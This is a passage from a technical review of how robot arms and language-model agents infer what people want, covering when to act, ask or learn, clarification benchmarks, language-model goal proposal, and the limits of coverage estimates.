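### Acting, asking or learning

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the requirement that the robot can carry out any step. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes these outcomes in words. A second such model then judges which descriptions match the person's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction narrows the options, and the arm responds to what remains:

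| Options that remain | Response |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carry it out |
| More than one option | Ask the person what they meant |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask the person to correct a movement by remote control, and learn from it |

Before judging the descriptions, the model lists what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list includes the possibility that the person may be left-handed, so "none of the above" gets a substantial probability if all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole. Without this step, the model was strongly biased towards the right-hand hole.

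Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases, half with ambiguous instructions, and aimed to include the right options 85% of the time. They then tested it on 40 cases. In one task, the arm had to place a cup in one of two bins. In the 20 ambiguous cases, an earlier method without calibration chose a wrong movement 40% of the time and succeeded 50% of the time. With calibration and questions, the arm chose a wrong movement 10% of the time, succeeded 65% of the time and correctly asked for help the remaining 25% of the time. After it learned from people's corrections, its success rate rose to 80%, but its rate of wrong movements also rose, to 20%.

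The system also took less of people's time than two other methods of learning from corrections. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when they watched the arm and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the controller triggered requests for help. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken clarification as a single step because answering a question is easier than steering the arm.

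"None of the above" here means only that none of the ten movements does what the instruction asks, which is narrower than "neither" in the kitchen. The arm may have interpreted the instruction correctly but lack the skill to carry it out. Learning from a correction then adds a skill but doesn't add an intent. If the model's list of possible meanings doesn't include what the person actually meant, the arm may still choose a wrong movement with confidence.

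### Why the guarantee can fail for a missing intent

Suppose the kitchen arm's designers collect 80 calibration cases, and the person wants the cup or the bowl in all of them. When someone later steers towards the sponge, the model gives the cup a probability of 0.97, so only the cup remains and the arm acts without asking. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because nobody in the calibration cases wanted the sponge.

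If the set contains the right answer for 85% of known wishes, but 20% of real wishes are for something the arm always mistakes for the cup, then the set contains the right answer for only 68% of real wishes (0.8 × 85%). Including a "neither" option doesn't prevent this, because the arm discards that option whenever its probability is too low.

The test by Yuan and colleagues can't reveal such a failure, because they drew the test and calibration instructions from the same list. They do recalibrate after the arm learns from corrections, because it then generates different movements. A change in what the person wants would also require new calibration data, but the designers may have no sign that it has happened.

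It would be better to collect the calibration cases in the person's own home, as Ren and colleagues suggest, with the person stating what they want while the robot gathers data. Unforeseen wishes would then appear about as often as they do in daily life. Labelling 400 multi-step cases took about four hours, so the work isn't prohibitive. But the person has to state each wish accurately, and the designers have to wait long enough for rare wishes to occur.

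Even perfectly representative data guarantee only average performance. If a tenth of the cases involve a missing intent, the arm could fail in all of them and still meet an 85% target overall. The target also doesn't account for the stakes, so choosing the wrong playlist counts as much as pouring boiling water into the wrong container. The value-of-information rule would treat these errors very differently.

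### Whether language-model agents ask

People often give language-model agents incomplete requests, and recent tests show that the agents frequently carry on without asking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with something missing or ambiguous. It tested five models with four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, in 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and followed every rule in the complete version, even rules the shortened request left out. The agents could ask questions but received no replies, so the last column is an estimate that replaces each run containing a question with the same system's results on the complete request.

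| Request | Finished | Followed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Inputs or sources missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal is easy to notice. The published figures imply that the agents asked a question in at least 24% of runs where the goal was missing, and the answers could have almost tripled their success rate. When the rules were missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete requests but broke an unstated rule in 95% of runs. They are not to blame for breaking rules nobody had told them, but the figures imply that they asked a question in fewer than 10% of these runs. The robot arm that lacked a feature for the cup's angle had the same problem, because nothing in its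 model indicated that something was missing.

The harness made a large difference to how often agents asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests when using one of the four harnesses, compared with between 8.5% and 10.7% when using the others. A company may therefore be able to change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave agents altered task descriptions and a way to ask for the missing requirements. When the sorting rule was missing, some agents didn't ask for it and put an object in a different box from the one they chose with the full description. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning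 effort increased.

### Whether the questions help

Agents also ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 website tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and answered the agent's questions. The agents completed 69% of the requirements with the original instructions, but only 44% with the rephrased requests. They asked just 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of those were about a requirement the user had left out.

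Requiring an agent to ask did not fix this. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rephrased requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. With the original instructions, its score on tasks that involved taking actions fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users answered with new constraints instead of revealing their original intent. The scoring still followed the original instructions, so an agent could lose points for obeying the new constraints.

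Better questions would prevent only some of these failures. Li and colleagues looked at the cases where rephrasing a request lowered the score. In 59.9% of them, the agent had worked on everything the user mentioned and still got at least one requirement wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned. Agents that misapply what people have already told them will also misapply some of the answers to their questions.

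Well-chosen questions can still improve results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant that applies the value-of-information rule without a fixed list of intents. A language model generates several intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the answers a person with each intent might give, and estimates how much those answers would improve its next action. On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

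This procedure reduces the problem of a missing intent but doesn't eliminate it, because the assistant simulates answers only for the intents that the language model has proposed. If none of them resembles what the person wants, the calculation omits the most useful answer, as it did for the arm that had never represented the sponge.

Other researchers have trained models to ask better questions:

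- *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about things that affect a programming task and that the user can probably answer. It matched the performance of GPT-5 with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.
- *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides three to five pieces of information in each task and lowers an agent's score for needless questions. Training on this score improved the agents' questions and the share of tasks they completed.

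*LHAW* (2026) counts questions as needless if they repeat an earlier question, ask about something the request already states, or come in a set of three or more that brings too little improvement to justify asking them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models differ widely in how they ask for clarification on LHAW's 285 incomplete tasks. A rule that works well with one model may therefore lead another to ask far too much or too little.

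### Acting first and accepting corrections

A system can also learn what someone wants by acting and seeing whether they object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this possibility in REVOIR. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often judged that asking first had no advantage.

In the kitchen example, suppose the person incurs a penalty of 3 for correcting a wrong movement. The arm then helps with the right object if the person wants the cup or the bowl, and otherwise hands back control.

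acting = 0.792 × 10 + 0.008 × (10 − 3) + 0.2 × (0 − 3) = 7.38

Acting is now slightly better than asking, which is worth 7, even with a 20% chance of a missing intent. This holds only if the person can undo the mistake. If the movement knocks the sponge into hot oil, the original value of −20 applies and the arm should ask.

The arm must also interpret the correction correctly. In Jonnavittula and Losey's drawer example, the person steered away from the notepad, but the system had no hypothesis that explained why, so a clear "no" would help more than another push on the joystick.

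The person also has to notice the mistake. In the study by Li and colleagues, simulated users judged 56% of failed website actions to be complete when the agent reported back. After they saw what had changed on the site, the figure fell to 27%. A person can see a robot arm move towards the wrong object, but they may never check whether an agent sent the right email.

### What an interruption costs

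The kitchen example assumed a penalty of 1 for asking, and recent work with language-model agents does little to help estimate the real figure. Li and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both used language models to play the users, so the questions didn't interrupt anyone's real task. Li and colleagues cite a study that replaced simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users were more polite and wordier than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Real people may therefore leave more for an agent to ask about, and they may also be less patient with its questions.

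The cost also depends on what else the person is doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that share one person's attention. When an agent lacks a piece of information, it can search old records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

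pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p and α are both 0.5, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three, so further searching soon becomes a poor use of time.

An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it continues. But each question can delay the answers that other agents need. Wang and colleagues show that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone is always optimal. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

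If someone has never expressed a wish before, no record contains it. Then p is 0 in the formula, every search fails, and only the person can supply the answer. An agent that searches anyway may find an old wish and mistake it for the current one. Wang and colleagues exclude this risk by assuming that a successful search always returns the right answer.

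## Adding new intents to the set

If the arm asks what the person wants and the person answers "the sponge", the answer helps only if the arm can add the sponge to its intent set. New intents can come from the person's demonstrations, a camera's view of the scene or a language model's proposals. All three make missing intents rarer, but a larger set also slows inference and makes a poor fit harder to detect.

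### Learning an intent from demonstrations

A person can teach the system a missing intent by demonstrating it. After five demonstrations, Zurek and colleagues' robot arm could help with a goal or skill that had previously only lowered its confidence. But giving five demonstrations is hard for someone who struggles to do the task once, and the system may learn something narrower than the person meant.

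*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tries to fix this narrowness. In its example, a person shows a robot how to put a paintbrush in a bag. A reward learned from this may cover only paintbrushes, although the person wants to pack art supplies. The system gives a language model the demonstrations along with ordinary movements in the same scene, such as the shortest path, and the model describes the intent that explains the difference. When a new object appears, the model judges whether it has the same role in that intent. It matches modelling clay to the paintbrush, so the robot reuses the reward it has already learned, but it doesn't match a toothbrush, despite the similar name.

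In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, the system had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by about 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones.

This extends the person's demonstrated intent to new objects, and it isn't always clear how far to extend it. The paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", but the clay fits only the broader description. Amin and colleagues warn that the language model may vary unpredictably in how abstractly it describes an intent. Their system doesn't yet calibrate its confidence or abstain when uncertain.

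### Reading goals off the scene

A camera can supply goals that nobody has demonstrated. In the vision-only system built by Belsare and colleagues, an object detector counts the objects in view, and a clustering algorithm divides the camera's three-dimensional image into that many groups of points. The centre of each group becomes a possible goal. The system then scores each goal:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the person's input + 0.7 × e^(−distance to the goal)

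The machine's share of control rises with the highest score, up to a limit of 0.8.

The camera made the biggest difference in a task where 18 people had to reach between two objects to grasp a third. The comparison system's list contained only the outer two. People did significantly worse with that system than with no assistance. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.1 with the camera system and 1.6 when steering alone. One participant said the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". According to Belsare and colleagues, people could complete the task only because the machine never had more than 80% of the control.

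The camera system had little or no advantage in the other tasks. When the list was complete, it took about 10% longer than the system with the list and needed about 16% more joystick input. When someone moved objects during the task, the two systems did not differ significantly in time or effort.

The camera finds objects, but not what people want to do with them. In this system, every goal the camera finds is an object to grasp, and the researchers specified in advance where objects could be put down. The kitchen arm would find the sponge but would not represent wiping the table with it as a possible goal. It would also miss a sponge in a closed drawer.

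### Having a language model propose goals

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to work out what someone might do with the objects in view. While the person steers the robot, the model lists plausible pairs of a skill and an object, such as pouring into a pot or going to a door. It leaves out actions that make no sense at that moment, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty. A second model call uses images of the robot's recent movements to pick the most likely pair. The system runs this second step several times in parallel and announces its guess only if enough of the answers agree. It takes over only if the person presses a key to confirm.

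Thirteen people used CASPER to steer a mobile robot through three household tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% without assistance and 40.3% and 45.0% with two older methods that infer the target from the gripper's movement. In one error, an older method chose a box of sweetener as the place to pour pasta because the gripper had moved closer to it than to the pan.

Agreement between repeated answers doesn't show that the right intent is on the list, because every answer comes from the same list. If the right intent is missing, the request for confirmation protects the person, but each wrong guess interrupts them. Liu and colleagues note that an intent in CASPER is only a skill and an object, so the system can't represent a preferred path or style of movement. It also doesn't learn new skills.

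### Goals as particles

Fu and colleagues keep several proposed goals in play and help without asking for confirmation. Their method is a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by maintaining a set of guesses, called particles, and weighting each one by how well it fits the evidence. Here, each particle is a possible goal. In most shared autonomy, the particles would be a fixed list and only the weights would change. In this method, a language model also replaces the particles as the task goes on:

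1. The language model receives a description of the scene and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected. Parallel calls propose goals, each consisting of an action and an object, such as "open the oven".
2. The system groups proposals that mean the same thing. Each goal's starting weight is its share of the proposals that the system keeps.
3. For each goal, the system calculates how the arm would move to help. The goal gains weight if the person's joystick input points in a similar direction.
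4. If the input points away from the movement for every goal, the arm doesn't help. The language model takes this mismatch into account in its next proposals.
5. If a goal's weight exceeds 0.8, the arm helps with it, but the machine's share of control is only 0.1. The system caps every weight at 0.95 so that it doesn't become overconfident.

The weights follow Bayes' rule, with a version of the noisily rational model based on direction:

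P(input | goal) ∝ exp(β × (cos θ + 1))

θ is the angle between the person's input and the arm's helpful movement for that goal. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite.

The language model also writes the short programs that produce these movements. If the arm has no program for a new goal, the person does the task by hand. The system records the route and uses it to write a program for next time, so it can add both a goal and a way to help with it.

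In the kitchen, suppose the cup is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the bowl is 30 degrees to the right, and the sponge is 60 degrees to the left. The language model has proposed the cup and the bowl, with starting weights of 0.53 and 0.47. A push towards the sponge is 30 degrees from the cup's direction (cosine 0.87) and 90 degrees from the bowl's (cosine 0). With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds for the cup by about 2.4. After two updates the cup's weight is 0.86, and the arm starts helping with the cup.

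The rule against helping doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if the input is more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal. It wouldn't take effect until the arm had passed the cup and the person was still pushing towards the sponge. A drawer beside a notepad would cause the same delay.

The wrong help does little harm, partly because the person keeps most of the control, whatever goals the language model proposes. If the person and the machine push in opposite directions with equal strength and the machine's share of control is 0.1, the arm still moves the person's way at 80% of full strength.

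### What 95% coverage means

The system needs a rule for when to stop collecting proposals. Fu and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimator, a statistical method for judging how much a sample has missed:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once ÷ total number of proposals)

Goals that have come up only once suggest that there are other rare goals that haven't come up yet. If 8 of the first 20 proposals are goals that appear only once, the estimated coverage is 60%, and the system continues. It stops at 95%, which it would reach with these 40 proposals:

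| Proposed goal | Times proposed | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 20 | 0.53 |
| Pick up the bowl | 18 | 0.47 |
| Pick up the sponge | 1 | dropped |
| Push the plate | 1 | dropped |

Two goals appear only once, so the coverage is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. In practice, the system then drops both, including the sponge. A goal that accounts for 2% of the model's proposals has only about a one-in-five chance of appearing at least twice among 40 and so staying in the set.

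The 95% estimates the probability that the model's next proposal will repeat an earlier one, not the probability that the set contains what the person wants. If the model proposed only the cup and the bowl, many times each, the coverage would be 100%, even for someone who wanted the sponge every evening. High coverage shows only that the model has started to repeat itself, though low coverage is a useful sign that it has more to propose.

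### What the user study found

Fu and colleagues tested the system with 12 people and a robot arm on a table. They put markers on the objects so that recognition errors would not affect the results. Participants used the new method, CASPER, a system called SAPS and no assistance. SAPS blends the person's steering with a pretrained robot controller, and participants told it their goal aloud.

In two of the three scenes, the new method and CASPER started with the same programs for relevant tasks. People succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new method than with CASPER or SAPS. Compared with unaided steering, the new method led to similar success rates and completion times, but people spent less time steering.

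In the other scene, the system started with no programs, and people did the tasks three times with the new method. The first time, they had to steer through each task themselves. By the third time, they succeeded in every trial, compared with about 67% of trials with SAPS. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new method overall, and one preferred steering alone.

Less steering is a benefit, particularly for someone who tires easily. But the participants were 22 years old on average and half had experience with robots, so most could do the tasks alone. The study can't show whether the method would help someone finish a task they otherwise couldn't.

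CASPER also did much better in Liu and colleagues' study, where it clearly beat unaided steering, than in this one, where participants complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The studies used different robots, tasks and language models, and each team found that its own system worked best. Together, they give stronger evidence that proposed goals can work than that any one design is best. In both, the researchers chose ordinary tasks that a language model is likely to propose, such as opening a cabinet or putting away a toy, so unusual wishes would have been a harder test.

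### Choosing a goal and coming up with one

Other tests separate two steps: putting the right goal on a list and choosing it from that list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to a set of goals that changes during a conversation. Someone may start with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "vanilla cake for 12" and later add "no dairy". The paper's system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals, remove those that no longer apply and rank the rest. To rank them, GOOD has the model pick the more likely goal in each of several pairs, then counts wins and losses.

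They tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates was certain to include the right answer, ranking by pairs was correct every time, while simpler ways of asking the model were correct 56% to 63% of the time. When the system had to generate ten candidates itself, the right answer could be missing. Ranking by pairs was then correct only 33% of the time and lost its advantage over the other methods, which scored between 27% and 37%.

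*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap with recordings from smart glasses. In 3,477 short clips, 348 people acted out scripts, each with a known goal for a digital assistant. For instance, someone puts one item in a recycling bin and holds another, and the goal is to find out whether the second item is recyclable. The models also received speech transcripts, simulated app data and summaries of earlier recordings.

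On a subset of clips with four similar answers, people chose correctly 93% of the time and the best model 84%. On the full set, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 88% of the time. When it had to come up with the goal itself, it averaged 0.55, where a very relevant goal scores 1 and a borderline one 0.5. Another language model assigned the scores, and it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Larger models did better on both tasks, and models have improved since, so 0.55 is not an upper limit. But the gap between choosing a goal and coming up with one shows how much a multiple-choice test can overstate a system's ability to infer goals in daily use.

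*Do You Even Know What I Want?* tests whether language models can find goals that a person left out. Each planning problem has two to six goals, and the robot's list of them is missing at least one. The models receive this list and a plan that would achieve all the goals if the person's beliefs about the starting situation were right. Some of those beliefs are wrong, so the models have to work out which results of the plan the person wants.

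The table shows how often two models found every hidden goal without adding a false one. The figure after each arrow is the rate when the model first asked questions and another language model, playing the person, answered them.

| Planning problem | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18% → 55% | 27% → 35% |
| Making and serving snacks | 24% → 32% | 25% → 22% |
| Delivering packages | 32% → 42% | 45% → 45% |
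| Directing planetary rovers | 29% → 39% | 56% → 52% |
| Directing satellites | 8% → 9% | 15% → 16% |

No model asked a question unless instructed to. The best result without questions was 56%, and the average for each model was well below that. Questions helped Gemma a lot with the blocks but made little difference to Qwen overall. They also led both models to add false goals more often, from 17% to 33% of answers for Gemma and from 11% to about 36% for Qwen. An assistant that acts on a false goal may do something nobody asked for, so adding a false goal is as serious as missing a real one.

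These are fairly small models, and stronger ones might do much better. The simulated person also sometimes gave wrong answers and sometimes just listed the goals, so the effect of asking questions is uncertain. Still, the models could compare a plan with the robot's list, and a household assistant usually has no such plan.

### The price of a larger set

Every extra goal takes computation. Exact Bayesian inference has to work out how someone would pursue each one, so the work grows in proportion to

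number of goals × planning effort per step × number of steps

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words. Checking 800 words takes more than five times as much work as checking 150, and a robot arm would have to do this while moving.

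The alternative proposes a few likely words and tests them against the person's actions. If someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", the program may propose "pink". If they then put a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely because the "p" is buried. With ten hypotheses at a time, the program gave the true word an average probability of 0.18, compared with 0.14 for a version that proposed words without testing them. It was about as accurate as exact inference over every possible word and used a fraction of the computation.

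Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also correct for words that the program proposes more readily than others:

weight of a new goal = P(goal and actions) ÷ P(program proposes the goal)

Without the division, a word could gain weight just because the program proposes it often. Fu and colleagues instead use how often their language model proposes a goal as that goal's starting weight. Neither method can give any weight to a goal that is never proposed.

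A larger set also requires more evidence from the person. Suppose all goals start equally likely, and each push is three times as probable if the person wants the cup as it is under any other goal. The probability that they want the cup passes 0.95 after three pushes if there are two goals, but takes seven if there are 50. Movement can't distinguish some goals until late in the task. Someone may want the cup to drink from, wash, fill, hand to a friend or move out of the way, and all five begin with the same reach. If the system lists them separately, each may have a probability of only 0.2, and an arm that waits for one goal to reach 0.8 never helps with the reach. The system can solve this by adding up the probabilities of goals that call for the same next movement, as in Javdani and colleagues' hedging.

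The most serious drawback of adding an intent is that other missing intents become harder to notice. Under Fu and colleagues' rule against helping, each goal accounts for every push within 90 degrees of its own direction. With the cup and the bowl 60 degrees apart on a flat table, the arm would recognize that neither goal fits for a third of all push directions. Adding one goal directly behind the arm puts every possible push within 90 degrees of some goal, so the rule can never apply, however many things on the table are still missing from the set.

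A complete set of intents would include the wish to make exactly these pushes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an intent of this kind fits any behaviour. The designer of a useful set therefore has to leave some intents out or make them very unlikely from the start, and can get this wrong.

### Do language models solve the problem?

Designers had to fix the set of goals in advance because nobody could list the relevant ones for every kitchen. Fu and colleagues make a strong case that language models largely remove this constraint, because they can list common-sense goals for the scene at hand and update them as it changes. Most of what people want in a kitchen is ordinary, so a model trained on descriptions of millions of kitchens should propose it. When the model misses a goal, the person can do the task by hand, and the system can learn from that. By this argument, help with tasks that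 no designer programmed is worth an occasional missing intent.

The opposing argument is that a language model makes the limits of the set harder to see without removing them. Anyone reading a list of two goals can see that the sponge is missing, but nobody can read every goal a language model might propose, and those goals change with the description of the scene. Dropping rare proposals also disadvantages people with unusual habits or needs. If someone always uses a saucer as a lid, the system may leave out that goal every day while its coverage stays above 95%. Giving the model the history of completed goals should help, but only after the person has managed without assistance.

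The format of the proposals also limits which intents can be added. A proposal made up of an action and an object can express "pick up the cup", but not "keep the cup upright" or "stay away from my face". The goals in Ma and colleagues' work are free text and can include conditions such as "no dairy", but a robot arm would still need a way to turn each condition into movement.

The case for language models is convincing for ordinary tasks, because they can supply many goals that a designer's list would lack, and weak assistance limits the harm when they don't. The claim that they remove the constraint goes too far, since models did much worse in the tests above when they had to produce the goal themselves. The user studies don't show how often a goal is missing in daily life, because the researchers chose the tasks.

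Designers could measure this by asking people at home to say what they want before they start, and checking whether it was among the model's proposals. They could also apply the Good–Turing formula to those wishes instead of the proposals. If 30 out of 200 recorded wishes had occurred only once, about 15% of future wishes would be new.
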